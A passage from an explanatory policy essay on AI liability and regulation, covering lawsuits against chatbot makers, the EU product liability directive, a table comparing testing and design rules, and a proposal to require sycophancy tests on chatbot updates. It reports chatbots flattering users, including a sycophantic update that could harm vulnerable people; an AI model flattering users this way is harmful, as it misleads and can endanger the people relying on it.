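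Courts are also slow. The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025, and no jury has yet heard their case. OpenAI has since released several generations of models. Executives who expect to win or lose the race within two years may give little thought to a verdict that could take five. When a company settles, as Character.AI and Google did, its rivals also get no ruling on what careful design requires.

The type of liability also affects a company's incentive to test. In a negligence case, a company can cite thorough testing in its defence, but hurried testing can be used against it. Under strict liability, being careful is no defence, so testing helps the company only if it prevents the harm. In both cases, a test can produce a written record that the company knew about a fault, so a badly advised company might prefer not to test. Rules that require testing remove that option, which is one reason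 to combine them with liability.

Amodei wants both rules and liability, and argues that a company that follows the rules should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough alone. They therefore disagree with Sacks about whether the threat of damages is enough without other rules. The arithmetic suggests that it isn't enough for rare catastrophes, but it could be for frequent harms that victims can prove, such as bad advice that costs customers money.

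Europe is about to make such cases easier to bring. A new product liability directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants won't have to prove that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and when a product is too complex for the claimant to explain, they may presume that it was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for companion chatbots. A company also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce, so a sycophantic update like the one in April 2025 could lead to claims if it made someone ill.

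### Which remedies reach testing, design and every competitor

A rule can't end a race if some of the runners are exempt, and one that lengthens tests may do nothing about flattery. The remedies differ widely on both counts:

| Remedy | Testing time | Human-like design | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Adds time before a model helps to build others, but not before public release | No effect | All frontier developers in the United States, if Congress adopts it |
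| White House accord | No minimum | No effect | Six companies, by promise only |
| June executive order | Up to 30 days of government access | No effect | Developers that volunteer |
| California's and New York's frontier laws | No minimum | No effect | Large developers |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Tests required; 20 business days appropriate for most | Some effect, through disclosure and a ban on harmful manipulation | Companies that offer their models in the EU |
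| Paris Call | No minimum | No effect | Ten companies, by promise only |
| Companion chatbot laws | No effect | Direct, but mostly notices and crisis protocols | Operators with users in the state |
| Liability | Indirect | Indirect | Companies that a court can reach and that can pay |

The AI Act comes closer than any other measure in force to making every leading competitor test for a set time, because few of them can afford to give up the European market. But a company can release a model in the United States before Europe, so the Act may delay releases only in Europe. The United States could close that gap with a similar requirement, and it has more direct power than any other government over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

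Laws on frontier models also miss many companion apps. A small company can build an affectionate chatbot on an open-weight model without training a model anywhere near the thresholds in these laws. Companion laws cover such a company, but the companies behind the largest general-purpose chatbots may argue that their products are assistants, not companions, even though more people turn to them for emotional support than to companion apps.

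No measure in the table requires a company to test each update for sycophancy before releasing it. Such a test takes days, so it would hardly slow a careful developer, and it needn't involve access to trade secrets. A legislature could require the test for any chatbot with more than, say, a million users, and require companies to publish the results in a common format. Parents, employers and journalists could then compare chatbots on something other than how clever or pleasant they are. If many users still chose the most flattering one, legislators would also have to set a limit on sycophancy that applied to every company.
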